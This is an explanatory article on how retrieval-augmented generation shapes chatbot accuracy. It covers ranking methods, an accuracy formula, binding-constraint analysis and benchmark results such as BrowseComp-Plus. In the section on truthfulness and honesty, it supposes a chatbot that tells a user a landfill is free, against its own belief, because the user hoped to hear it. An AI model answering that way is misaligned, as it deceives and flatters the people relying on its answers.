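# How much the truthfulness of AI models depends on what they retrieve

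## How does an AI system use retrieved text to answer a question?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have two sources of information for answering a factual question. One is the language model itself, which was trained on a large amount of text. The other is text that the system looks up after the question arrives, on the open web or in a private collection of documents. Engineers call this retrieval. The retrieval pipeline, which finds and selects text for the model, consists of crawlers, an index, search queries, a ranking method, and steps that fetch pages and choose passages from them. In 2020, Patrick Lewis and colleagues, many of them at Facebook AI Research, gave this design its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in a paper that combined a text-writing model with a searchable copy of Wikipedia.

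An answer based on retrieved text can be wrong because the page was wrong, the search missed a better page, or the model misread a good one. Readers often can't tell from the answer alone which of these happened.

### Parametric knowledge and where it runs out

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from training alone, named for its parameters, the billions of numerical weights that training adjusts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists three limits on this knowledge: models produce plausible falsehoods when a question goes beyond their reliable knowledge, they have no information about events after training, and they have little depth on private or specialised material.

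Leading AI models have stored nearly all well-documented facts, but they often fail to recall them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having stored a fact if it could supply it when shown the original passage up to that point. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they answered without generating intermediate reasoning first. The recall test was strict, since a model had to answer four versions of each question, two of them reversed (for example, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, instead of where Oasis played theirs). The leading models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25%.

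Unchanging facts from Wikipedia are the easy case. Suppose that someone in a rural American county asks a chatbot how much the county landfill charges to take a mattress, and that the county raised the fee from $15 to $25 on July 1, 2026. The new fee is a recent, rare and local fact, and parametric knowledge is weak on facts of each kind.

Many models could not have learned of the change in training because their data ends before it happened. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a release date of September 1, 2026 and training data that ends in June 2026, so a model released two months before the question could still have missed the change. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives an earlier cutoff, January 2026, for the older Claude Opus 4.8.

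Even the old fee probably appeared on very few pages. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy falls disproportionately as facts get rarer, and *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering questions about rare subjects, notes that models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones. A model might well give the fee for a large city's landfill instead.

The question is also unclear about place, because the user wrote "the county landfill" without naming the county. *MAPLE* (2026) tests models on questions like this, where the right answer depends on a location that the question leaves out, such as which grades count as primary school. Naming the county does not help a model that lacks the facts. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) asked 13 models of that year 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. The best model scored 56.8% on narrative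 questions, which were drawn from local news and forums, and none reached 15.5% on numerical questions.

Search can make up for much of what a model can't recall. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models separately on questions they had to answer from memory and questions for which they could search. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search; Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The two sets contain different questions, and the memory set kept only those that several open models had found hard, so the gap between the scores doesn't cleanly measure what search adds. The results do suggest that a model with modest recall can still search competently.

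### The landfill question, step by step

Before anyone asks a question, programs called crawlers copy web pages into an index, a database built for fast look-up. The web has no central registry, so crawlers find pages by following links. Google says its index holds hundreds of billions of pages. According to Google's account of how search works, some pages drop out at each stage between crawling and display. Site owners can also block crawlers. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for search and training data, and a site that blocks the search crawler will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, except perhaps as a bare navigational link.

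If the county never posted the new fee, the information is missing from the web, and no retriever or model can supply it. Researchers call a topic with little reliable material online a data void. If the county did post the fee, but on a page that no crawler reached, the fault is in the pipeline. Gao and colleagues note that search engines rarely index county newsletters, forum threads and municipal reports in full, so local facts are at risk of being missed this way. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, argue that duplicates, spam and outdated pages in an index also limit how well every later stage can work, because filtering never removes all of them.

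When the question arrives, the system has to decide whether to search, and in many products the model makes that choice. Anthropic's *Web search tool* guide says Claude searches for current prices and recent events but answers from its training when the knowledge is stable. A model that treated landfill fees as stable knowledge would answer "$15" without searching, and the error would come entirely from the model.

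If it does search, it seldom uses the user's own sentence as the query. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the system typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, and may add details from saved memories or a rough location inferred from the user's internet address. Google describes a related technique, query fan-out, in which a model issues several queries at once. A question about a weedy lawn, for example, might lead to searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. For the mattress, a good query names the county and the year, but the system may leave out the county or use the wrong one because the user's connection runs through a server elsewhere. Poor wording is the model's failure, even though it happens inside the retrieval pipeline, while a wrong location comes from the software around the model.

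The retriever takes the query and returns a ranked list of documents. The older way of ranking counts words, and its standard formula is BM25, from the 1990s:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

For each word *t* of the query *q*, *f(t,d)* is the number of times the word occurs in document *d*. The factor IDF is large for words that few documents contain, so "mattress" counts for much more than "cost". The fraction makes each further repetition of a word add less to the score, and it lowers the score of a document whose length |*d*| is above the average *L*. Engineers choose the constants *k₁* and *b*. BM25 is fast, and Dai and colleagues regard it as still relevant. Its weakness is that it matches only the exact words of the query. If the county's fee schedule reads "transfer station: bedding and box springs",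 it scores nothing for "mattress" or "landfill", while a junk-removal firm's advertisement that repeats both words scores well.

Embedding-based ranking, also called dense retrieval, is meant to match passages to the query by meaning. A neural network turns each passage and the query into embeddings, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, all the same length. A passage's score measures how closely its list aligns with the query's, and is commonly their dot product (the numbers multiplied pair by pair, then added up). Training moves a question's embedding towards those of passages that answer it and away from those of passages that don't, so a passage about "bedding" can match a question about a "mattress" even if they share no words. The typical failure is to retrieve a passage that is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question. For example, a passage giving the neighbouring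 county's mattress fee is almost identical in meaning to the one the user wants, but is useless to them. Many systems combine the two methods.

Neither score accounts for whether the text is true. Web search engines also consider signs of quality, such as how many pages link to a page and how reputable those pages are. These are only indirect signs of reliability, and a small county's reliable website may attract few links. If the index contains the right page and the query was sound, a bad ranking is a failure of the retriever.

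A ranked list usually includes snippets, short excerpts from each page. *OpenResearcher* (2026), a project that trains search agents, treats snippets as incomplete evidence and gives its agent separate operations for searching, opening a page and finding text within it. OpenAI's search tool for developers has the same three actions. A snippet might show "mattress: $15" but omit the line above it, "rates until June 30". The model decides whether to open the page, and stopping at the snippet would be its mistake. A fetch can also fail for reasons outside the model's control. For example, the tool can run on stored copies alone, and a copy made in June would show the old fee.

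The system selects passages from the opened pages because a model can read only so much at once and answers less accurately when much of the material is irrelevant. Dai and colleagues showed this with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on 500 questions. With one good passage, it got 43.2% right. With the same passage among nine unhelpful ones, it got between 22.2% and 26.6%, depending on the order, about the same as with no retrieved text (23.6%). With only unhelpful passages, it fell to 8.0%. Current models are far stronger, so the sizes of these drops are a poor guide to today's products, but developers still work to reduce the problem. Recent Claude models, for example, can write and run code that filters search results before the model reads them, so the model does some of the selection itself.

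Now the model writes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sets out the classic account of this step as a formula:

$$P(a\mid q,D)=\sum_{d\in D}P(a\mid q,d)\;P_{\text{ret}}(d\mid q,D)$$

The chance that the system gives answer *a* to question *q*, given a collection of documents *D*, is a sum over the documents. Each term is the weight the retriever puts on a document multiplied by the chance that the model gives answer *a* after reading it. Suppose the retriever puts weight 0.8 on an old page with the $15 fee and 0.2 on the new schedule, and the model copies whatever it reads without error. The system will then give the outdated answer, "$15", four times out of five. If the weights were swapped, the same model would give the correct fee four times out of five.

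Present-day chatbots generally read several passages together, so a model that is given both fees can compare the dates and use the later one. The formula leaves out this comparison. The better a model is at making it, the less a poor ranking matters. The model is at fault if it has both passages and fails to compare them.

Finally, the system cites its sources. In Anthropic's tool, each citation includes the source's address, title and up to 150 characters of its text, which may be too short to include the date a fee takes effect. OpenAI notes in a newer edition of its developer guide that a model often consults more sources than it cites. It also warns ChatGPT users on its help page that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. If a link leads to a real page that does not support the sentence beside it, the error is the model's, regardless of the quality of the search.

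### Searching once and searching repeatedly

The simplest systems go through these steps only once. OpenAI's earlier developer guide describes a fast mode in which the model sends the user's query to the search tool and passes on the results, without any planning. If the first results are all junk-removal advertisements, the answer is based on those advertisements.

A search agent is a model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Given the same list, it could look up which body runs the landfill, learn that the county calls it a transfer station, search for that body's 2026 fee schedule and open the document. According to Anthropic's guide, a single fact typically takes one to three searches and a comparison takes ten or more. OpenAI's deep research mode can go through hundreds of sources. The agent's big advantage is that it can recover from a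 bad ranking, because the retriever can find the right page on any query in the session, not only the first.

Repeated searching can also cause new failures. *AgentIR* (2026) describes an agent that, on its eighth turn, searched for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric" and got generic, irrelevant results. The agent writes out its reasoning before each search, and that reasoning contains clues about what it is looking for, but a conventional retriever receives only the query. The paper proposes a retriever that reads the reasoning too. It is hard to say whether the model or the retriever caused the failure, since the model wrote an ambiguous query and the retriever lacked the context to clarify it. Dai and colleagues also warn that one misleading snippet may affect a long chain of reasoning, so poor results late in a session may stem from a page the model misjudged near the start. Any test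 of whether retrieval is the binding constraint on accuracy has to account for these interactions between the model and the retriever.

### Truthfulness, groundedness and honesty

Suppose a junk-removal firm claims on its website that the county landfill takes mattresses for free, and a chatbot repeats the claim with a link to the page. The answer is grounded, because the cited text supports it, but it is untrue, because the county charges $25. If the chatbot had answered "$25" and linked to a page about opening hours, the answer would have been true but ungrounded. A checker can test groundedness by comparing the answer with the cited page, but testing truthfulness requires evidence independent of that page.

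A new model can be better than its predecessor at answering questions with search but worse at staying grounded in documents supplied to it. Cheng and colleagues reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% on questions answered with search, compared with 63.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 69.0% on grounding, compared with 74.2%.

Honesty is a separate question of whether a model states what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as lying when it contradicts its own belief in order to make someone accept the contradiction as true. The paper defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions, with no pressure on it, and accuracy as whether that belief matches the facts. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60).

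By this definition, the chatbot that reported free disposal may have been honest. If it believed the firm's page, its statement was false but matched its belief. If it would have told a neutral questioner that the landfill charges a fee, but wrote "free" because the user plainly hoped to hear it, it lied, even though it cited a source. Ren and colleagues deliberately excluded prompts that present new evidence because such prompts may change what the model believes. Every web search presents new evidence, so their scores do not directly apply to a chatbot that has just read a page.

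## What would it mean for retrieval to be the binding constraint?

Two papers use the phrase "binding constraint" about AI systems that answer from retrieved text, and they reach opposite conclusions. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested commercial chatbots on same-day news and concluded that the constraint was connecting a question to the evidence for it. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested much smaller models and concluded that the constraint was using the evidence, since the models mostly failed even when given a passage containing the answer.

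The two findings conflict only if every system has the same binding constraint. The binding constraint is the factor whose improvement would raise accuracy more than a comparable improvement elsewhere in the system, and it can differ between systems.

The phrase "binding constraint" comes from optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best choice within limits. Suppose a bakery wants to bake as many loaves as possible today, and has enough flour for 500 but enough oven time for only 300. Oven time is the binding constraint, because an extra hour would yield more loaves, while extra flour would not. Each limit has a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the result would improve if the limit were slightly looser, so the multiplier for flour is zero.

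Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, applied the idea to poor countries. Because a government can't fix everything at once, they advise starting with the constraint with the largest multiplier, which need not be the largest distortion. A country that taxes foreign borrowing very heavily may gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax if firms there see little worth investing in.

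Whether a factor is the binding constraint also depends on the factors it works with. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, argue that a lack of skills holds back growth only where skills are scarcer than the other things firms need. Schooling in Ghana expanded after 1970 while income per head stagnated, which suggests that years of schooling were not the main obstacle. Retrieval and reading complement each other similarly, since retrieving a good page does little to help a model that misreads it.

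### A formula for accuracy

The text a system retrieves for a question can be of three sorts. It may contain sufficient evidence, meaning that a careful reader could work out the correct answer from it. For the mattress question, that could be the county's new fee schedule, or the old and new schedules together if both carry dates. The text may instead be misleading, such as a page that gives the old $15 fee as current. Or it may contain nothing useful either way, such as a page of opening hours. Overall accuracy *A* is then an average over these cases:

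$$A = s\,u + m\,v + (1-s-m)\,p$$

Here *s* is the chance that the system retrieves sufficient evidence and *m* is the chance that it retrieves misleading evidence. The model answers correctly with probability *u* when it has sufficient evidence, *v* when it has misleading evidence and *p* when it has no useful evidence.

This meaning of "sufficient" is stricter than the one in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which did much to popularise the idea. *Sufficient Context* defines a text as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer, even a wrong one. The advantage of that definition is that a system can apply it without knowing the truth. But it would group the outdated $15 page with the new fee schedule, and the formula has to distinguish them.

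The value of *p* can be well above zero. The best models Joren and colleagues tested, which date from 2024, were right 35–62% of the time when the text was insufficient by their definition. Parametric knowledge explains part of this, but the models also correctly answered some questions they had failed without any text, so an incomplete page can still help.

Perfect retrieval would mean *s* = 1 and *m* = 0. Accuracy would then equal *u*, and the gain would be:

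$$u - A = m\,(u-v) + (1-s-m)\,(u-p)$$

With a perfect search engine, questions that used to come with misleading text gain *u* − *v* on average, and those that used to come with useless text gain *u* − *p*. Both gains depend on how well the model reads, so the search engine's value depends partly on the model.

Perfect use of sufficient evidence would mean *u* = 1, with everything else unchanged. The gain would be:

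$$s\,(1-u)$$

A model could also improve by resisting misleading pages better, which could add at most *m*(1 − *v*), or by knowing more, which could add at most (1 − *s* − *m*)(1 − *p*). It can't reach these maximums for a fact newer than its training data, because a model that has neither learned nor retrieved the county's new fee can at best guess it or admit that it doesn't know.

### Two invented systems

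Take two systems with equally good retrieval, *s* = 0.70 and *m* = 0.10, but different models. All the numbers are invented.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with sufficient evidence (*u*) | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy with misleading evidence (*v*) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy with no useful evidence (*p*) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Overall accuracy (*A*) | 0.735 | 0.13 |
| Gain from perfect retrieval | 0.215 | 0.02 |
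| Gain from perfect use of sufficient evidence | 0.035 | 0.595 |

The strong model's accuracy is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.735. Its *v* can be higher than its *p* because they are averages over different questions, and misleading pages may be more common on topics the model knows well. Retrieval is the binding constraint for the strong model, while the use of evidence is the binding constraint for the weak model, by a factor of about 30.

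Retrieval is equally good in both systems, so no one could tell from the pipeline alone whether it is the binding constraint. With the strong model's values of *v* and *p*, perfect retrieval is worth more than perfect use of sufficient evidence only when *u* is above 0.77.

The definition depends heavily on what "comparable" means. For the strong model, raising *s* by one percentage point adds 0.75 points of accuracy if the new evidence replaces useless text, and raising *u* by one point adds nearly as much, 0.70. Retrieval binds because it has more room to improve: it fails on 30% of questions, while the model fails on only 5% of the questions for which it has good evidence. A fairer comparison is to remove the same share of each factor's failures. Halving the retrieval failures would add about 11 points, and halving the reading failures about 2. The formula leaves out costs, so an engineer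 on a budget who compares the gain per dollar could reach a different conclusion.

The binding constraint also changes as a system improves. If the weak model learned to use sufficient evidence perfectly, its accuracy would rise to 0.725. Perfect retrieval would then add 0.275 to its accuracy, up from 0.02 before. A conclusion about what limits an older model may therefore be wrong for its successor, even if the search engine is the same.

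### What the formula leaves out

A search agent writes its own queries and chooses which pages to open, so a better model can raise *s* as well as *u*, even though the formula treats *s* as separate from the model. Suzgun and colleagues attribute most of the errors in their test to retrieval, but acknowledge that writing queries and selecting sources are abilities of the model. So even where retrieval is the binding constraint, improving the model may help more than improving the index.

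Improving *s* can also make *u* worse. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that better retrieval did not always go with better answers. One interpretation it offers is that extra evidence can make a question harder to answer. Suppose the strong system starts fetching 20 pages instead of 5. Sufficient evidence now turns up for 80% of questions and useless text falls to 10%, but the model has more to read, so *u* drops to 0.82 and accuracy falls from 0.735 to 0.706.

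Hausmann and colleagues describe a similar hazard in trade policy. Cutting the tariff on imported parts can leave a country worse off if a high tariff still protects the goods made from those parts, because the cut makes an overprotected industry even more profitable. They argue for starting with the reform that has the largest direct gain because side effects are less likely to cancel it out.

Another assumption is that the model would do as well on questions that gain good evidence from better retrieval as on those that already had it. The first group may well be harder, since it is difficult both to find evidence for and to answer questions about obscure facts or several linked facts. If the strong model got only 75% of that group right, perfect retrieval would add 0.155 instead of 0.215.

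For truthfulness, the most serious omission is that accuracy doesn't distinguish an abstention from a false answer. If the strong system always gives an answer, it answers 26.5% of questions falsely. If it instead abstained whenever it had no useful evidence and couldn't answer correctly without it, its accuracy would still be 0.735, but it would answer only 10.5% of questions falsely, with no change to retrieval. Joren and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 often gave wrong answers in this situation instead of abstaining. A study that reports only accuracy would miss this improvement, so it helps to report the rate of false answers as well.

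### Four tests and their biases

The simplest test is to disable search and see how far accuracy falls. A large fall shows that the system depends on retrieval, but it doesn't show that retrieval is what limits the system, because the fall gets larger as retrieval improves. Suppose the strong model scores 0.20 without search. Disabling search would lower its score by 0.535 with its present pipeline and by 0.75 with a perfect one, even though retrieval in the perfect pipeline has no room left to improve.

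Multiple-choice questions can bias the result the other way, because lucky guesses raise the score a system gets without search and make it look less dependent on retrieval than it is. With search disabled, the chatbots Suzgun and colleagues tested still got 51–61% of five-option questions right, where blind guessing would get 20%.

Accuracy without search is also a poor estimate of *p*, because a model can do worse with useless text than with no text, as Llama 2 7B did in the test by Dai and colleagues.

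A more informative experiment changes one part of the system and keeps the rest fixed. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) did this for AI agents that look things up in records of past conversations. It combined three ways of storing a conversation (raw excerpts, extracted facts and summaries) with three retrievers: BM25, an embedding-based retriever, and a hybrid in which GPT-5.2 picked the best entries from the other two. GPT-5-mini then answered 1,540 questions with each of the nine combinations.

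Average accuracy was 57.1% with BM25, 73.4% with embeddings and 77.2% with the hybrid. The storage method mattered less. For any given retriever, the best storage method beat the worst by 8 to 13 points. (The paper's summary gives a range of 3 to 8 points, which doesn't match its detailed results.)

The effect of swapping a component depends on which alternatives the researchers include. Most of the 20-point spread between retrievers comes from BM25, and the other two are less than 4 points apart. The hybrid also uses a language model to judge relevance, so some of the apparent gain from retrieval comes from that model's judgments. Because GPT-5-mini wrote every answer, the experiment can compare the effects of changing the retriever and the storage method, but it can't measure the effect of changing the answering model, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

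The results of swapping the answering model are harder to interpret when that model also runs the searches. A new model writes different queries, so *s* and *u* change together. Researchers can give every model the same saved set of retrieved pages, which isolates reading but prevents agents from searching again.

Another approach is to assign a cause to each wrong answer. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses three categories. In a retrieval failure, no retrieved passage comes from the right source. In a packing failure, the evidence is missing from the final text given to the model. In a generation failure, the model has the evidence and still answers wrongly. Yuan and colleagues also classified the errors in their experiment. Retrieval failures occurred on 11–46% of all questions, depending on the combination, while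 failures to use a relevant entry occurred on 4–8%.

The errors a study examines can determine which bottleneck it finds. *TaSR-RAG* (2026) analyzed only errors for which the system had retrieved the evidence, which excluded outright retrieval failures. It reports that 64.5% of the failures it analyzed occurred after retrieval and ranking, and concludes that reasoning is the main bottleneck. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) included retrieval failures, and attributed 32.5% of errors to retrieval, 31.0% to generation, and the rest to the system's own intermediate decisions. The main type of failure varied by task.

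Most classifications also allow only one cause per error. An agent might write a vague query, get an outdated fee schedule and then fail to notice its date. Fixing any one of these mistakes might have produced a correct answer, but the classification records only one of them. Yuan and colleagues label an error a failure of use if the system retrieved even one relevant entry, although some questions need several. Labellers often disagree, too. Suzgun and colleagues had three AI models label each error, and all three chose the same label only 54.5% of the time. When each chose a different label, the researchers used a fixed order of priority to pick one.

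Counting failures, even with flawless labels, doesn't measure how much fixing them would improve accuracy. In the hypothetical weak system, about 32% of errors occur on questions without sufficient evidence, but perfect retrieval would raise accuracy by only 0.02, because the model would still get 85% of questions wrong with good evidence.

In an oracle test, researchers give a model the right documents and check whether it answers correctly. This test comes closest to the definition of a binding constraint. Accuracy with the right documents estimates *u*, and subtracting the system's ordinary accuracy from it gives the gain from perfect retrieval.

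The estimate of *u* is too low if the "right" documents don't settle the question. Pandey's oracle passages only had to contain the words of the answer. One of the questions was which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, so a passage that mentions Denmark in a list of football results could count as right. A model would be sensible to decline to answer from that passage, but the test would count this as a failure.

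Purpose-built datasets have the same problem. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label questions from MuSiQue, a dataset that supplies 20 text snippets with each question. Gemini labelled the snippets insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. Its labels had matched human labels on 93% of a separate set of 115 examples, so labelling errors probably explain at most a small part of that figure.

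An oracle test that gives the model only the right documents produces too high an estimate. Real searches also return outdated and irrelevant pages, which the model has to tell apart from the right ones. To make the reading task realistic, researchers can add the right document to the search results instead of replacing them. The test then measures the value of a search that always finds the right page but still returns bad ones. A model may also already know the answer and only seem to have found it in the text, so Pandey reports separately on questions that each model could and could not answer unaided.

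## How much do answers improve when the right documents are supplied?

In *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered 14.58% of a set of hard research questions correctly when it searched with BM25 and 93.49% when it received the relevant documents directly. This gap is some of the best evidence that retrieval limits search agents. But it doesn't measure the quality of the retriever alone, because a stronger model closed much of it with the same search tools.

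### The BrowseComp-Plus experiment

The questions come from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI designed so that the answers are hard to find but easy to check. *AgentIR* gives a simplified example in which the task is to name an artist who won a certain award, comes from a country that has been in the European Union since 1995, and had a famous track in the early 2010s that he produced in the back room of a small studio.

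Developers usually run BrowseComp on the live web, which changes daily and is searched differently by each search engine. Chen and colleagues replaced it with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so that every model could use the same retrievers on the same pages. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it look for pages that supported each clue. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages established every clue, and 830 questions passed. The researchers also added distractors by splitting each question into about seven simpler searches and collecting the pages that Google returned. The average question has 6.1 evidence documents and 76 distractors.

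Each search returned five documents, cut to their first 512 tokens (roughly 400 words), and the model decided how often to search. The researchers compared BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding-based retriever from Alibaba. The table shows some of their results, and its last two columns are for the embedding-based retriever. Evidence recall is the share of a question's evidence documents that the model's searches returned.

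| Model | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, embeddings | Evidence recall | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 7.8% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 35.3% | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 36.9% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 50.8% | 10.2 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 73.2% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 79.0% | 21.7 |

The better retriever raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 21 points. In the oracle test, with all the evidence documents in its prompt, its accuracy rose by another 58 points. Annotators reviewed the questions it still got wrong and confirmed that the documents answered them, so those errors came from the model. Qwen3-32B, a weaker open model, improved from 10.4% to 83.25%, and for another 6% of questions the documents were too long for it to process. In the accuracy formula, both models had a high *u* and a low *s*, so retrieval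 limited their accuracy most.

### Finding evidence is partly the model's skill

With the same retriever and the same documents, GPT-5 got twice as many questions right as GPT-4.1. This seems to be mainly because it found more of the evidence (79% compared with 37%). Better reading probably explains only a small part of the difference, since GPT-4.1 answered 93% of the questions correctly when it had all the evidence.

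The BM25 results show most clearly how much retrieval depends on the queries. Chen and colleagues also submitted each whole question to BM25 as a single query. The top 100 results contained 4.7% of the evidence documents on average, and the top 1,000 contained 13.7%. GPT-5 searched the same collection with the same retriever but wrote its own queries, about 23 per question. It saw at most about 116 results per question, and those contained 61.7% of the evidence.

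Writing good queries depends partly on what a model already knows. In the example about the artist, the agent guessed that the musical subgenre with a "euphoric finale" was progressive house and that the country was Sweden, Finland or Austria. Both guesses were right (the artist is Otto Knows, from Sweden), and they greatly narrowed the search. A model that already knows more can make better guesses of this kind, so it gets better results from the same retriever.

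Reasoning for longer also helps. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a setting for low, medium or high reasoning effort. With the embedding-based retriever, going from low to high effort raised the smaller model's searches per question from 2 to 24, its evidence recall from 17% to 49% and its accuracy from 13% to 35%. The larger model's evidence recall rose from 23% to 53% and its accuracy from 25% to 43%.

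More searching is only part of the explanation. At high effort, the smaller gpt-oss model searched as often as o3, about 24 times per question, but it found less of the evidence than o3's 73%. Finding more evidence also doesn't always improve accuracy much. Claude Opus 4 found considerably more than GPT-4.1 but was only slightly more accurate.

Moving from GPT-4.1 with BM25 to GPT-5 with embeddings raises accuracy by about 56 points. Changing the retriever first adds 21 points, and then changing the model adds 35. In the opposite order, the model adds 41 and the retriever 14. The model accounts for more of the gain in either order, although the split would be different with other models and retrievers. GPT-5 with BM25 also beat GPT-4.1 with embeddings by 20 points.

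Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, without changing the search engine, achieved 35 of the 58 points that GPT-4.1 gained from receiving the evidence in the oracle test. The oracle gain therefore depends on the model as well as the search engine. A developer who saw only the oracle result might spend a year improving the index when switching to a new model would have helped more.

A better retriever can still make the same agent much more accurate. *AgentIR*, from March 2026, tested Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open search agent, on the same benchmark. The agent scored 37% with BM25, 52% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 68% with the paper's new retriever, which reads the agent's reasoning as well as its query. GPT-5 had scored close to 68% with an ordinary retriever seven months earlier. Some of the new retriever's gain comes from the agent, which writes the reasoning. With a retriever trained in the same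 way but given only the queries, accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower, depending on the agent and its tools.

Scores from the two papers are only roughly comparable. When AgentIR reran the larger gpt-oss model at high effort with BM25, newer software alone raised its accuracy from 28.7% to 36.0%.

If an agent can make up for a weak retriever, retriever quality should predict answer quality less well for agents than for simple systems. Samuel, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Relevance* by combining 15 retrieval setups with several report-writing pipelines, all using the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They scored each retrieval setup on how well its top results covered the facts a good report should contain, and each report on how many of those facts it included with a proper citation.

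On 19 complex topics, the correlation between retrieval scores and report scores was 0.81 for a pipeline that searched once, 0.49 when that pipeline made three queries, and 0.29 for one that looked for gaps in its findings and searched again. A correlation of 1 would mean that the retrieval score predicted the report score perfectly. With only 15 setups, 0.29 is too weak to distinguish from zero. On a second dataset, with simpler questions, a pipeline that made ten queries had a correlation of 0.87, so making more queries doesn't always lower the correlation. The researchers didn't run the repeated-search pipeline on that dataset.

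Searching repeatedly helped when the retriever was poor, but it did not produce the best reports. With plain BM25, the pipeline that searched repeatedly covered 49% of the facts, compared with 45% for the pipeline that searched once. When each used its best retrieval setup, the repeated-search pipeline covered 57% and the single-search pipeline covered 61%.

### The best retriever depends on the task

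Embedding-based retrievers did much better than BM25 on BrowseComp-Plus, but Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found the opposite for scientific papers. They wrote 1,200 questions with the help of a language model and gave DR Tulu, an open search agent, a fixed collection of nearly 200,000 papers to search. Half of the questions had a single correct paper. On these, with five results per search, DR Tulu scored 75.8% with BM25, 46.9% with an embedding-based retriever called gte-Qwen, and 38.7% with ReasonIR, a retriever designed for questions that require reasoning. On BrowseComp-Plus, ReasonIR had beaten BM25 by 17 points with a different agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch.

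The other half of the questions were open-ended requests for relevant literature. BM25 had no advantage on these questions. It scored 25.5% and gte-Qwen scored 26.0% on a measure of how many of the relevant papers the agent found.

Hu and colleagues attribute BM25's success mainly to the agent searching with strings of keywords, which suits a method that matches words. Results in their appendix weaken this explanation, because another agent, SearchR1-32B, writes its queries in natural language and still did much better with BM25 (35.0%) than with gte-Qwen (17.5%) or ReasonIR (12.9%).

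The length of the documents, which they also mention, seems a more likely cause. The papers average about 13,400 tokens, twice as many as the BrowseComp-Plus documents, and an embedding has to represent all of that in one list of numbers. BrowseComp-Plus was also easier for embeddings because the answer to 86.5% of its questions appears within the first 512 tokens of at least one document. The wording of the questions probably matters as well. Many of the SAGE questions contain titles and figures that BM25 can match exactly, while BrowseComp questions tend to describe things indirectly, such as by giving the year a country joined the European Union instead of the country's name.

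A developer can't expect the retriever that scored highest on a public benchmark to produce the same gain in their own system, because the gain depends on the documents, the questions and, to some extent, the agent.

### An oracle test of ranking alone

Zeng, Collins and colleagues (2026) ran a narrower oracle test in *CoSearch*, changing only the order of the search results. They tested two small search agents, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, on seven sets of questions about facts in Wikipedia. Each search fetched 50 passages, and the agent normally saw the top five. The oracle version moved any passages that contained the correct answer to the top and left the order unchanged if none did.

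The larger agent's average score rose from 0.546 to 0.626, a relative gain of 15%, and the smaller one's rose from 0.440 to 0.558, a relative gain of 27%. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, and 1 is a perfect match. These gains are far smaller than those in BrowseComp-Plus, partly because reordering can't help if the agent wrote a bad query or the right passage wasn't among the 50. Zeng and colleagues conclude that retrieval is a key bottleneck. Their result supports this for ranking, but it can't show how much of the remaining shortfall comes from retrieval and how much from the agent's reasoning.

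The oracle also chose passages using the correct answer, which no search engine has. Zeng and colleagues then trained a real ranking model together with the agent. During training, this model's reward depended partly on the correct answers, but in the tests it ranked passages without them. It achieved about a quarter of the oracle's gain for both agents.

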